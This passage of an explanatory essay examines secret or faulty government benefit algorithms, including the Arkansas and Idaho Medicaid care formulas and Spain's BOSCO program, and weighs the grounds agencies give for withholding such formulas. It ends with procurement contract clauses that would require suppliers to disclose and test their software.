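| 14 May 2018 | The state judge rules for the plaintiffs | The agency can't use it for anyone until it adopts the rule properly |
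| 1 October 2018 | A new rule takes effect, and the judge then lifts his order | The agency has lawful authority again |
| 11 April 2019 | The Arkansas Supreme Court dismisses the agency's appeal as moot | None |

None of these rulings found that the formula was a bad way to allocate care. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice but rejected her claims that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. That makes sense, because the system had exact standards but didn't tell people what they were. The state judge, Wendell Griffen, objected that the agency's public notice about adopting the formula hadn't mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change.

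An agency can fairly easily satisfy a ruling about notice. The week of Griffen's decision in May 2018, the agency got approval for an emergency rule that brought back the same method. Griffen suspended the rule and held the agency in contempt. Almost a year later, the Arkansas Supreme Court voted five to two to overturn the contempt order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and held that the emergency rule had been proper.

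Stopping the formula also harmed some of the people the change was meant to help. Legal Aid wanted nurses to set hours again, but a federal official told the state that its funding terms didn't allow nurses to use discretion. De Liban said the official's position contradicted the evidence and the federal agency's own practice. By June 2018 the state had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people waiting for an annual assessment.

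De Liban's account of the campaign, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says that a court threw out the algorithm and that the legislature told the state to get rid of it. The court did throw it out in the summer of 2018, but it let the agency go back to the formula after following the right procedure. Pressure from legislators and the press probably did more to end it. According to the same account, the state replaced it with a simpler algorithmic system that found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care. Three of those who lost care sued because the agency had cut them off while their appeals were pending. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* reports that the 2023 settlement gave each of them $120,000 and the rest to Legal Aid for fees and costs. The agency also agreed to continue benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opts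 out.

### What kept people from seeing in

When De Liban took the first cases, he knew only that the state had brought in some kind of computer system. After he sued, he learned that there was an algorithm and what it contained. This was institutional secrecy that ended with disclosure. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017) called the formula "secret" when it announced the state lawsuit, meaning that officials had kept it from public comment.

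That differs from claiming a trade secret, as Idaho did for its own home-care formula. The Arkansas court records contain no sign that the agency, the software company or interRAI, the non-profit research group that licenses the formula, ever made such a claim. The closest thing is a protective order in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas approved in September 2016. It restricts the use of other people's care plans and assessment reports to protect their privacy, and does not cover the formula or the software. Somebody may have raised the point in a letter or a deposition, but a claim of secrecy would have been awkward when the flowchart had been in a journal for 16 years. The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) also gives a short public summary of the same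 groups. Dobbs could not have learned from either publication that Arkansas was using the formula, which version it had, or how many hours it assigned to each group.

Technical illiteracy was at least as big an obstacle, and it extended well into the agency. Craig Cloud, who headed the division that ran the programme, and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Nurses told De Liban's clients that the computer had made the decision. An agency in this position can disclose the formula and still be unable to answer questions about it.

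Complexity mattered less than either side sometimes implied. Legal Aid counted 16 pages of algorithm, and a printed copy ran to about 20. Fries could work through a case during a trial, and De Liban, a lawyer who couldn't understand the formula at first, later explained it at workshops across the state. The formula was therefore neither de facto nor technically inscrutable.

Secrecy and technical illiteracy allowed the supplier's faults to last, although the faults weren't themselves a kind of opacity. Outsiders had no specification to check the results against, and insiders couldn't calculate a result themselves. No remedy for opacity would help explain the hours attached to each group, because the agency had lost the data that might have justified them.

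### Fries's washing machine

Fries agreed that most people couldn't easily understand the formula, but he didn't see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said, as quoted in the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. A more complex formula can account for more differences between people, which he thought served the public better. He argued that at some point people have to trust that a group of smart experts has found a sensible method. De Liban replied that if a formula is too complex for the state using it to understand, nobody can know that it is working properly or notice its errors.

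Fries has a point, because people often rely on medicines and machines they couldn't explain, and a formula that everyone could follow might treat very different disabilities alike. The old system was no easier to inspect, since a nurse's judgement leaves no flowchart to work through. State officials said that system had invited favouritism, although people in the programme pointed out that the state had shown no evidence of this. Fries had also advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and he called it "really stupid" that the state did neither.

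But an error in the formula is harder to spot than a broken washing machine, which leaves the clothes dirty, because a wrong number of hours looks like a right one. Dobbs could see that 32 hours wasn't enough, but she couldn't tell whether the state had decided to be stingy, a nurse had scored her too low, or a programmer had mishandled cerebral palsy. People in the programme also couldn't choose another formula the way the owner of a bad washing machine can return it and buy another brand.

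Trusting the experts would also have meant listening to their reservations. Bjorkgren and colleagues wrote that their sample was too small to give stable figures for every group, and that they had studied only one kind of client in one state. Arkansas also had to trust the software company that installed the formula, and until the trial no one with Fries's knowledge had checked its work.

De Liban's conclusion therefore seems right, though it doesn't depend on complexity as much as his reply suggests. A state can safely use a formula that most of its staff don't understand if someone who does understand it tests the software and keeps testing it. Fries needed only part of a day in court to find that Jacobs's result was wrong. If he or a colleague had worked through a few dozen assessments before January 2016, including some for people with diabetes and some for people with cerebral palsy,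 they would probably have caught both faults before anyone lost care because of them.

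## Trade secrets, gaming and security: the grounds for withholding a formula

Arkansas officials never gave a good reason for keeping their home-care formula from the people it affected. Agencies that do give a reason usually say that the formula is commercially valuable, that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, or that publishing the formula would help attackers. Each of these claims is true of some systems, but agencies often make them without showing that they apply to the formula in question.

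### A trade secret with no competitors

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes steps to keep it secret. An agency that withholds a formula on this ground therefore needs to show that secrecy gives the formula commercial value and that someone has kept it confidential. It also needs to show that disclosure would do more harm than leaving people unable to check decisions about them.

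Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for support that lets about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that people had started contacting him about sudden cuts of 20% or 30% in their annual budgets. When he asked how the state had set the new amounts, officials said they couldn't tell him because it was a trade secret.

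The secret was a spreadsheet that Idaho had developed for its own programme. Nobody was competing with the state to set these budgets, so it is hard to see who could have profited from copying it. The ACLU of Idaho sued in January 2012, according to its case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Eppink says a federal judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks, ruling that cutting someone's care by $20,000 a year for a secret reason violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

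Most people who want a formula file a request under a public records law rather than sue, and these laws usually exempt trade secrets. The exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act covers commercial information that a federal agency obtained from a "person", which includes a company but not the agency itself, so an agency would struggle to use it for a spreadsheet its own staff wrote. State laws vary. A partial settlement in Idaho lets anyone inspect and copy the state's budget-setting models and tools, and bars the state from relying on certain exemptions in its records law.

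### What the formula left out

The formula was easy to follow once Eppink had it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how an assessor recorded a person's needs on a six-page form and entered them into a computer. The software started from a fixed amount, called the constant, and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It then adjusted the total for her remaining answers in the same way to reach her budget.

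State analysts had used statistical software to fit the tool to past records, so it was a learned model. It was still readable, like the fitted version of Anna's heating grant. Anyone with the spreadsheet could trace K.C.'s case and check the sum, but couldn't tell whether her age should have cost her $3,190.68.

To judge that, the plaintiffs needed to know about the data. The analysts had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The analysts loaded 998 records into the software, which could use only 733 of them, and nobody found out at the time what was wrong with the rest. The state had thus fitted the tool to 21% of its original records. (The court gives the unused share as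 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. That might have been true if the missing records had been random, but the state's own analyst found that a change in record-keeping had left the region around Caldwell substantially underrepresented. Judge Lynn Winmill also thought that, with so many known errors, there were probably others nobody had found.

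The formula was of some use to the plaintiffs, since their experts told Eppink that its structure also had statistical flaws. But they needed the data and the analysts' testimony to show how unreliable it was. Eppink put the cost of testing the tool at about $50,000. The court awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for four years' work, and noted that understanding the tool had been crucial to their arguments.

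State officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than the tool allowed, but Winmill replied that this didn't help the people who needed more. The state had never checked how many of them there were. It had meant to test the tool regularly, but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit was under way. It took four years to prove that the formula was bad, although getting it had taken only weeks. In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to produce a plan for improving and testing it.

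### Teaching to the test

The argument for withholding a formula to prevent gaming assumes that people can change the facts it uses without changing what those facts are supposed to measure. It also assumes that the agency wouldn't notice, and that people couldn't guess what to change without seeing the formula. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it gets people good results they don't deserve, so someone who uses a published formula to avoid an unjustified refusal isn't gaming it.

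Nobody can game the deduction for K.C.'s age, but Idaho's assessors also used a commercial questionnaire, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised, which asks how well a person performs tasks such as copying a circle or saying their last name. The people assessed could look at their completed booklet but not copy it, and hearing officers wouldn't let them use it as evidence. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cause it substantial economic loss and that confidentiality prevented "teaching to the test".

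This worry has some basis, because a family could coach someone to fail particular tasks. But they could also guess, without seeing the booklet, that failing would bring more support. Assessors met each person and looked at medical records, which would catch some false answers. The gaming argument is stronger for the older French risk scores that counted how often a claimant logged in to a website, since anyone can easily change that. It is also fair to ask whether an agency should rely on a fact that is so loosely related to a person's circumstances.

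Winmill compared the publisher's possible loss with the risk of error, without deciding how much gaming there would be. The risk was large because assessors copied and added scores by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A person couldn't prove a mistake in a booklet that the state kept out of the hearing. He told the state to let people use the parts they needed, and suggested limiting the harm to the publisher with protective orders, which restrict what someone can do with confidential material.

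### The manual that cost Idaho its new tool

The state agreed to replace the budget tool and chose another commercial assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A), from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). An assessor and the participant would rate each of 49 items from 0 to 4 on the type of support needed, how often it was needed, and for how long each day. People would receive their ratings and the scoring key, but not the assessors' manual on what to consider under each item.

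The plaintiffs wanted people whose budgets had fallen to get the manual on request after their assessment, with each person signing a form about copyright. This partly met the gaming objection because recipients would already have given their answers, although they would have the manual before the next year's assessment. AAIDD refused to let participants have the manual under any circumstances, but sold it on its public website, apparently without making buyers certify that they were qualified. This weakens the claim that the contents had to stay secret.

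In a 2023 *Memorandum Decision and Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the state withhold the manual altogether. Without it, she wrote, the assessment would be a "black box", and a person couldn't effectively question an assessor who claimed to have followed the instructions. "Black box" here meant institutional secrecy, since the manual was readable and she had a sealed copy.

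AAIDD had already given notice that it wouldn't renew its contract, and it later stopped working with Idaho. People in Idaho had won access to the manual for a tool that the state could no longer use. Twenty other states and the District of Columbia used the assessment, according to *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023), so AAIDD could do without Idaho's business. This is evidence for the commercial argument that a supplier with plenty of other customers may leave rather than disclose.

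The dispute doesn't explain the whole delay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) accepts that it derailed the settlement, but the state had missed its June 2022 deadline more than a year before Dale's ruling. One reason was a federal funding condition that would have required the state to run the old and new assessments side by side. The state postponed the new one without asking the court for more time, and Winmill held it in contempt for that. He didn't blame it for choosing the SIS-A, which a working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had reviewed beforehand. Apparently nobody had thought to ask about the manual.

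A court-appointed special master has been working with both sides since late 2024 to help carry out the settlement. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities (2025) reported in September 2025 that the state had narrowed its choice to three assessments, but there was still no new system as of November 2025, according to the ACLU's case summary. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* states that, in the meantime, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, so the faulty cuts stopped long before any replacement of the tool.

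The delay has caused other problems. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators reversed parts of a 2022 pay rise for companies that support disabled people at home. Some legislators said the rise had been for expanded services and a new budget tool that never arrived. One provider warned that the cut would force some companies to close.

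### Security, and a Spanish electricity discount

Anyone who withholds code on security grounds needs to show that publishing it would reveal a weakness attackers could use, and that the agency can't fix the weakness or remove the sensitive part first. Security engineers generally design systems to stay safe even if an attacker knows everything except the passwords and keys. Old government software may not meet that standard, which is a good reason to allow time for repairs but a much weaker reason to keep the eligibility rules secret permanently.

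Spain's government used this argument about BOSCO, a program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The rules are in published regulations, so Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, could write its own calculator. Civio compared its calculator with BOSCO and found that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified.

Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of technical documents and test results but exempted the code on intellectual-property grounds. Civio lost in court in 2021 and again in 2024. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court rejected both the intellectual-property and the security objections and held that Civio was entitled to the code.

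Civio found faults in BOSCO long before winning, because the program was supposed to apply a published rule and an outsider could calculate the right answer. Eppink couldn't do that in Idaho, where no law specified what K.C.'s budget should be. But comparing answers shows only that a program goes wrong in the cases someone tries, while reading the code can show where the mistake is and who else it would affect.

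### When a secret score decides about someone

Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, and could dismiss those who scored badly. SAS treated its software as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The scores also depended on one another, so a teacher would have needed data on other teachers to verify her own.

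The court didn't order SAS to hand over its software. It reasoned that if an agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't challenge, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

This is an attractive answer to the commercial argument because the supplier keeps its secret and loses only an unfair use of it. It would have worked less well in Idaho's dispute with AAIDD. A school district can judge teachers in other ways, but Idaho still had to set thousands of budgets, and its existing tool was worse.

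In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-score case from February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court or regulator must individually weigh the firm's trade secret against the person's right to an explanation. An EU country therefore can't have a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever used an AI system to help make a decision, such as a benefits office. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including some that determine access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data-protection rule in the Austrian case, Article 86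 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Article 86 may be of little use to people refused by ordinary software. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so BOSCO probably falls outside it. The Act could therefore give a right to an explanation to someone refused by a neural network but not to someone refused by a faulty list of conditions.

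### Letting the errors decide

All of these courts had to weigh secrecy claims by people who stood to lose from disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. An agency is supposed to serve the public, but it may also want to save money or avoid embarrassment, and secrecy makes both easier. Cofone and Strandburg propose examining the pattern of a system's mistakes before accepting its owner's reasons for secrecy. Publishing error rates doesn't reveal the formula or show anyone how to game it.

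Mistakes should raise suspicion if they mostly go in one direction or fall much more heavily on one social group. Either pattern would create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut with a good explanation. As an invented example, suppose an auditor carefully rechecks 1,000 applications for Anna's heating grant and gets these results.

| Applicants | Entitled | Wrongly refused | Not entitled | Wrongly paid |
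|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 250 | 80 (32%) | 250 | 5 (2%) |
| Under 65 | 250 | 20 (8%) | 250 | 5 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 10 (2%) |

The office wrongly refuses people ten times as often as it wrongly pays them, and it wrongly refuses older people four times as often as younger ones. It would have to explain both patterns. If it couldn't, it might have to disclose what the model predicts and which facts it uses, and perhaps show the weights to an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure to be made in stages and to vary by audience, so a competitor needn't get everything a regulator gets.

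The test is good because it doesn't depend on trusting the agency's motives, but it works only if somebody knows the right answers. Before Idaho abolished human reconsideration of budgets, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. That should have prompted questions, but it can't show that the errors were mainly in one direction, because people who think their budgets are too high don't ask for a review. The state could have measured how often budgets were too low or too high by reviewing a random sample, but it never did. A rule that makes errors trigger disclosure therefore also needs to require a search for errors.

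### Checking a secret without publishing it

The case for secrecy is strongest for systems such as fraud checks, where the people who would gain most from the details are often the ones the agency is trying to catch. There is also a reasonable case for keeping standardised assessments secret, because coached answers could make the results less useful and the publisher needs income to keep testing its product. In such cases the agency can let someone examine the system without publishing it.

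Sealed review is the simplest option. Dale read the SIS-A manual without making it public, and a protective order could have let lawyers and experts use it too. Sealed review works well in a lawsuit but does little for the many people who never sue. Even in a lawsuit, a judge who reads a formula alone may miss what an expert would notice.

A trusted examiner can help more people. The plaintiffs in Idaho suggested that independent assessors, trained in the SIS-A and with access to the manual, could help people challenge their results and testify for them. Dale mentioned this as a possible alternative to disclosure. She was more doubtful about the state's idea of a second assessment by someone new, which she thought might only postpone the problem. The second assessor might reach a different score, but the person being assessed still couldn't tell whether either assessor had followed the manual.

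*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agency could make a cryptographic commitment to its formula. Before deciding any cases, the agency feeds the formula and a random number into a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the formula, and the agency can't feasibly find a different formula that gives the same string. If someone appeals a decision, the agency can show a judge the formula and the random number. The judge runs the function again and checks that the result matches the published string.

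The agency could also give Anna a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula, applied to her data, produced her refusal. The proof would reveal nothing else about the formula. She would know that officials hadn't invented a special rule for her or changed the formula after she complained. In Arkansas, a commitment to the version the state had officially adopted could have revealed that the supplier's version was different.

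But a commitment to a bad formula only proves that the agency used it consistently. Idaho could have proved to K.C. that it had calculated her budget exactly as planned without her learning that 2,779 records were missing from the tool. Kroll and colleagues' method is therefore most useful when people suspect that an agency is breaking its own rules, and someone still has to examine the rules to find out whether they are flawed.

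### Rules that nobody announced

Idaho's formula was secret even though no supplier owned it, so no contract term could have made it public. Its staff had in effect made policy in a spreadsheet, where a deduction of $3,190.68 for someone's age looks like a technical detail but can have as much effect as a rule. Legislators usually debate how much support disabled people should get, and US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it.

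The staff may not have been hiding much on purpose. Eppink asked each official he questioned under oath how the assessment became a dollar amount, and each named a colleague who supposedly knew, until they were "pointing around in a circle". An agency can therefore claim that a formula is a valuable secret even if nobody there understands it. Eppink concluded that the state hadn't realised how bad the tool was.

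The process for challenging a budget had unannounced rules too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that a person could get more money only by showing a need related to "health and safety", a phrase from a 2011 state law that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. A programme manager applied her own judgement, and the department told people they had lost without telling them why. Winmill ordered it to define the phrase and say what evidence people needed. By then he had also rejected three versions of the letter announcing a person's budget, because none reliably explained why the budget had gone down.

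## Contract clauses that require disclosure

Idaho's own staff wrote the state's budget formula, so the state could hand it over when a judge ordered it to. An agency that buys its software may have nothing to hand over. Public records laws mostly cover records the agency holds. Some also cover records a contractor keeps for the agency, but rarely the contractor's own design files. A court can order the supplier to produce those files, but somebody has to sue first, and the supplier may fight the order. Public access therefore often depends on the terms of a contract that officials signed years before anyone lost a benefit.

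### Forty-two requests for records

In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much the public can learn through open-records requests. They filed 42 requests in 23 US states about six prediction programs, including tools for policing, bail and child welfare. They wanted to know what policy choices the programs contained and how well they worked. Answering those questions doesn't usually require source code.

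Of the governments that Brauneis and Goodman asked about their algorithms, only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the complete algorithm, with every factor and weight, and a substantial account of how it was developed. The county had commissioned this child-welfare tool from academics and owned the result. Elsewhere, suppliers claimed trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that poor record-keeping was a bigger obstacle. Agencies had often never recorded what they wanted an algorithm to do or whether it did it, and hadn't made their contractors explain how they built it. Some courts had also signed agreements with the foundation behind their bail tool that limited what they could release.

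The study is old, and its 42 requests weren't a random sample. But Brauneis and Goodman chose widely used and well-reviewed programs, so agencies with obscure ones would probably have done worse. NFOIC (2022), a US coalition that campaigns for open government, reviewed public records law in all 50 states and noted that cities often withhold even their contracts for technology purchases.

A Minnesota case suggests how much a purchasing term can matter. Drivers accused of drink-driving wanted the source code of the state's breath-testing machine, and the state replied that it didn't have the code. In *In re Commissioner of Public Safety* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court let an order for disclosure stand, noting that the state had claimed ownership of copyrightable material produced under the contract in its request for bids. The state then sued the manufacturer, and a 2009 settlement gave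 defence experts access to the code. After they had read it, the court accepted that the machine was generally reliable, so the code didn't help most of the drivers.

### What the supplier hands over, and who may see it

Amsterdam began drafting standard clauses in late 2019 with lawyers, suppliers and developers, according to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. Its early drafts, such as Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI*, led to similar terms for Dutch municipalities generally. *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, a set of clauses attached to a Dutch public tender, divides a supplier's obligations to the municipality into three packages, each with its own confidentiality rule.

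| Package | What the supplier provides | What the municipality may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural transparency | Purpose, design choices, assumptions, types of data, risks, who took part | Share and publish it |
| Technical transparency | Source code, specifications, development data, reasons for the choice of model, performance | Use it for an audit, keep business secrets confidential, then destroy them |
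| Explainability | The main factors behind one decision, what change of input would alter it, and whatever a person needs to contest it | Share and publish it |

A supplier that doesn't want to give the municipality its code can give it to an independent examiner instead, but must pay any extra cost. If the same information falls into more than one package, the municipality may choose which package's rules apply. A supplier therefore can't keep information out of an appeal just because it also belongs to an audit.

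The EU's model clauses are longer than Amsterdam's. European Commission (2023) published a first draft based on Amsterdam's clauses and the proposed AI Act, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) updated it after the Act became law. The new version requires the supplier to hand over technical documentation on delivery, whereas Amsterdam's clauses mostly make the municipality ask for it. The documentation covers the system's general logic, what it optimises for, where the training data came from and how the supplier cleaned it. It also includes test logs, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and a description of any relevant change during the system's life.

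The EU clauses mention source code only in an optional article on explaining individual decisions. *Redefining smart city platforms*, a guide published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), is stricter on this point. Its minimum requirements would have a supplier disclose both the code and the model to the buyer.

The clauses are weaker on the timing of updates once the system is running. The supplier must update the documentation at least whenever it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The supplier will usually decide whether a change qualifies, and it may regard a switch between two similar versions of a formula as too minor.

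Both texts let the buyer enforce these duties through an audit. The buyer can normally inspect the supplier once a year, interview its staff and visit its offices. The buyer then sets a deadline for fixing any defects, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The buyer may also publish the audit's conclusions. Neither text sets a fine, so the buyer would have to rely on its ordinary rights under the contract, such as claiming damages.

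### A short clause, tried on Arkansas

An agency that wanted fewer pages could start from something like this.

1. Specification. The agency and the supplier sign a numbered list of every condition, threshold and table the software applies. For a learned model, they instead agree on what it predicts, which facts it uses and how often it may be wrong for each group of people.
2. Handover. With the first version and every later one, the supplier delivers the source code, any fitted weights, a description of the training data and all test results. The agency keeps every version for ten years.
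3. Acceptance test. Someone who didn't write the software works out the right answers to a set of test cases from the specification alone, with at least one case for each condition. The agency doesn't use or pay for a version that gets a written rule wrong.
4. Changes. The supplier gives 30 days' written notice of any change, and lists the test cases that will come out differently.
5. Disclosure. The agency may publish everything except code, weights and personal data. It may show the code and weights to a court, an auditor or an affected person's expert, who must keep them confidential.
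6. Penalty. If the software departs from the specification, the supplier corrects it within ten working days, identifies everyone affected and pays for recalculating their cases. The agency withholds the monthly fee until this is done.

In Arkansas, the supplier installed a version of the home-care formula that didn't count diabetes, and it also miscoded cerebral palsy. Delivering the source code would probably not have exposed either fault, because nobody at the agency could explain the algorithm. Notice of changes wouldn't have exposed the diabetes fault, since the supplier had installed the wrong version from the start.

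The acceptance test would have caught both errors. A tester would invent a client whose only listed condition is diabetes, look up the right group in the specification, and see the software choose a different one. Diabetes must be the only listed condition because another, such as multiple sclerosis, would put the client in an earlier category and hide the software's omission of diabetes. A similar test would have exposed the cerebral palsy error.

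But the test only works if the specification is detailed. If the contract had only named the formula, both versions would have satisfied it, and the supplier's president could fairly have said his company had handled diabetes correctly. The tester also has to be independent, because a programmer who thinks diabetes doesn't count won't write a test for it.

If the faults had still gone undetected, beneficiaries' lawyers could have obtained the specification without suing, and the penalty would have required the supplier to find everyone it had harmed. None of these terms would have changed the number of hours officials assigned to each group.

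The diabetes fault might have passed testing under the EU clauses. They call for testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, which suits a learned model because any such model will sometimes be wrong. If Arkansas had required 80% accuracy, software that wrongly handled 19% of beneficiaries would have passed. The threshold for hand-written rules should be 100%.

An agency can also catch a version error fairly easily in a learned model, even an unreadable one. It saves the approved model's outputs for several hundred test files, then runs the same files again after installation. If the installed model has different weights, at least one output will almost certainly differ. This test wouldn't show whether the approved model was any good.

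### Which rules bind, and which cover hand-written software

Model clauses become binding only when a buyer puts them in a contract and a supplier signs it. The European Commission calls its model clauses a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. It also published a commentary and a lighter version for systems that aren't high-risk (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*).

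The Dutch clauses apply to software that produces predictions, decisions or advice using data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic. The Arkansas formula would probably qualify. According to ITU material on Amsterdam's proposals, decision systems often contain no self-learning logic but can still greatly affect residents. The EU clauses use the AI Act's narrower definition, but an annex lets buyers add algorithmic systems that fall outside the Act. A buyer who overlooked this option could easily leave out a program like Spain's BOSCO.

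In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write contract terms on data, intellectual property, performance monitoring and avoiding dependence on one supplier, in a purchasing memorandum called *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. But a companion memorandum from the same month excludes systems that operate only on rules people wrote. Neither memorandum covers state agencies, even when they spend federal money on programmes such as Medicaid.

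Another memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), covers only large language models, the kind behind chatbots. It requires agencies to obtain basic documentation and a way to report bad outputs. The executive order it implements directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

Canada's directive on automated decisions goes further for the departments it binds, and it covers systems that follow written rules. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. It must also retain the right to test the software and to let outsiders examine it for an audit or a court case. This would give a judge the version in use on the day of a decision, which people challenging Caf's old risk score have struggled to get.

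Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools is the strictest of these instruments. Builders must let the public inspect the records they used to build and validate a tool, and defendants can review the calculation of their own scores. Nobody may claim a trade secret to block disclosure in a criminal case. The law covers scoring grids as well as software, but only for decisions about bail and release before trial. It would not have helped a defendant like Eric Loomis, whose judge saw a risk score at sentencing, or the people whose care budgets Idaho had cut.

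Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish a record of what a tool does, how officials use it, what data it needs and who supplied it. Policy requires central government departments to comply, but no statute does. The standard covers statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
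| Dutch municipal clauses | Suppliers who sign them | Probably covered |
| EU high-risk clauses | Suppliers who sign them | Covered if the buyer adds them |
| US memorandum, April 2025 | Federal agencies | Not covered |
| US memorandum, December 2025 | Federal agencies buying language models | Not covered |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Covered |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Builders and users of pretrial tools | Covered |
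| UK transparency records | Central government, by policy | Covered if complex enough |

The US purchasing rules leave out software that follows hand-written rules, which is odd because an agency could check that software most completely. Each case has a right answer under such rules, so a supplier could reasonably promise to get every case right.

### Do the clauses work?

There is more evidence that governments adopt these clauses than that the clauses change anything. The Dutch texts come from real tenders, so public bodies have presented them to bidders, but the tenders don't show whether anyone later carried out an audit. There seems to be no published case of a supplier in default under either the Dutch or the EU clauses.

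Amsterdam publishes descriptions of its systems in the Dutch national register, including an algorithm for parking enforcement and a tool for coordinating work on safety and care. Each entry gives the system's purpose and status, the date of the last change and any impact assessments. This helps people who don't know that a system exists, as Tammy Dobbs didn't in Arkansas in 2016, but she would have needed much more information to check her hours.

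Other governments have been slow to fill their registers. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory, though the number has since grown. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI systems. An agency may therefore have a system that isn't listed.

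Suppliers sometimes refuse to disclose information. The publisher of a new assessment that Idaho intended to use withdrew rather than disclose the assessors' manual. If the state had required the manual when it invited bids, it would at least have learned of the refusal before building its plans around the product.

### Prices, bidders and unread documents

Disclosure costs suppliers money, and they will probably pass much of it on to the buyer. The EU clauses generally allow no extra fee for the work, but a supplier can raise its bid. The Dutch clauses allow a reasonable fee for help after the contract ends. Still, a price rise would have to be quite large to outweigh the cost of a faulty formula. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' legal fees came to about $400,000, not counting the harm to people who lost care.

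Some firms may not bid on contracts that require disclosure, and a small agency might end up with no supplier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that agencies weigh a bidder's commitment to openness alongside its price, which would reward disclosure without excluding firms that offer less. It also suggests making contracts conditional on sharing data, and notes that such approaches have several drawbacks. Scoring openness seems sensible for code but would be a mistake for the specification and test results, because without them an agency can't tell whether it got what it paid for.

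A town that buys a chatbot from a large AI company usually has too little bargaining power to change the company's standard terms. Often it buys from a smaller firm that has built a product on someone else's model, and that firm can't hand over weights or training data it never had. The EU clauses ask such a supplier to describe the outside tools it used and their licences, so the buyer at least knows which parts of the system it lacks information about. Buyers can gain bargaining power by all using the same clause, since a firm that can ignore one town may not want to lose every municipality in a country. They can also insist on things any supplier can provide, such as notice of a new version and permission to run their own tests.

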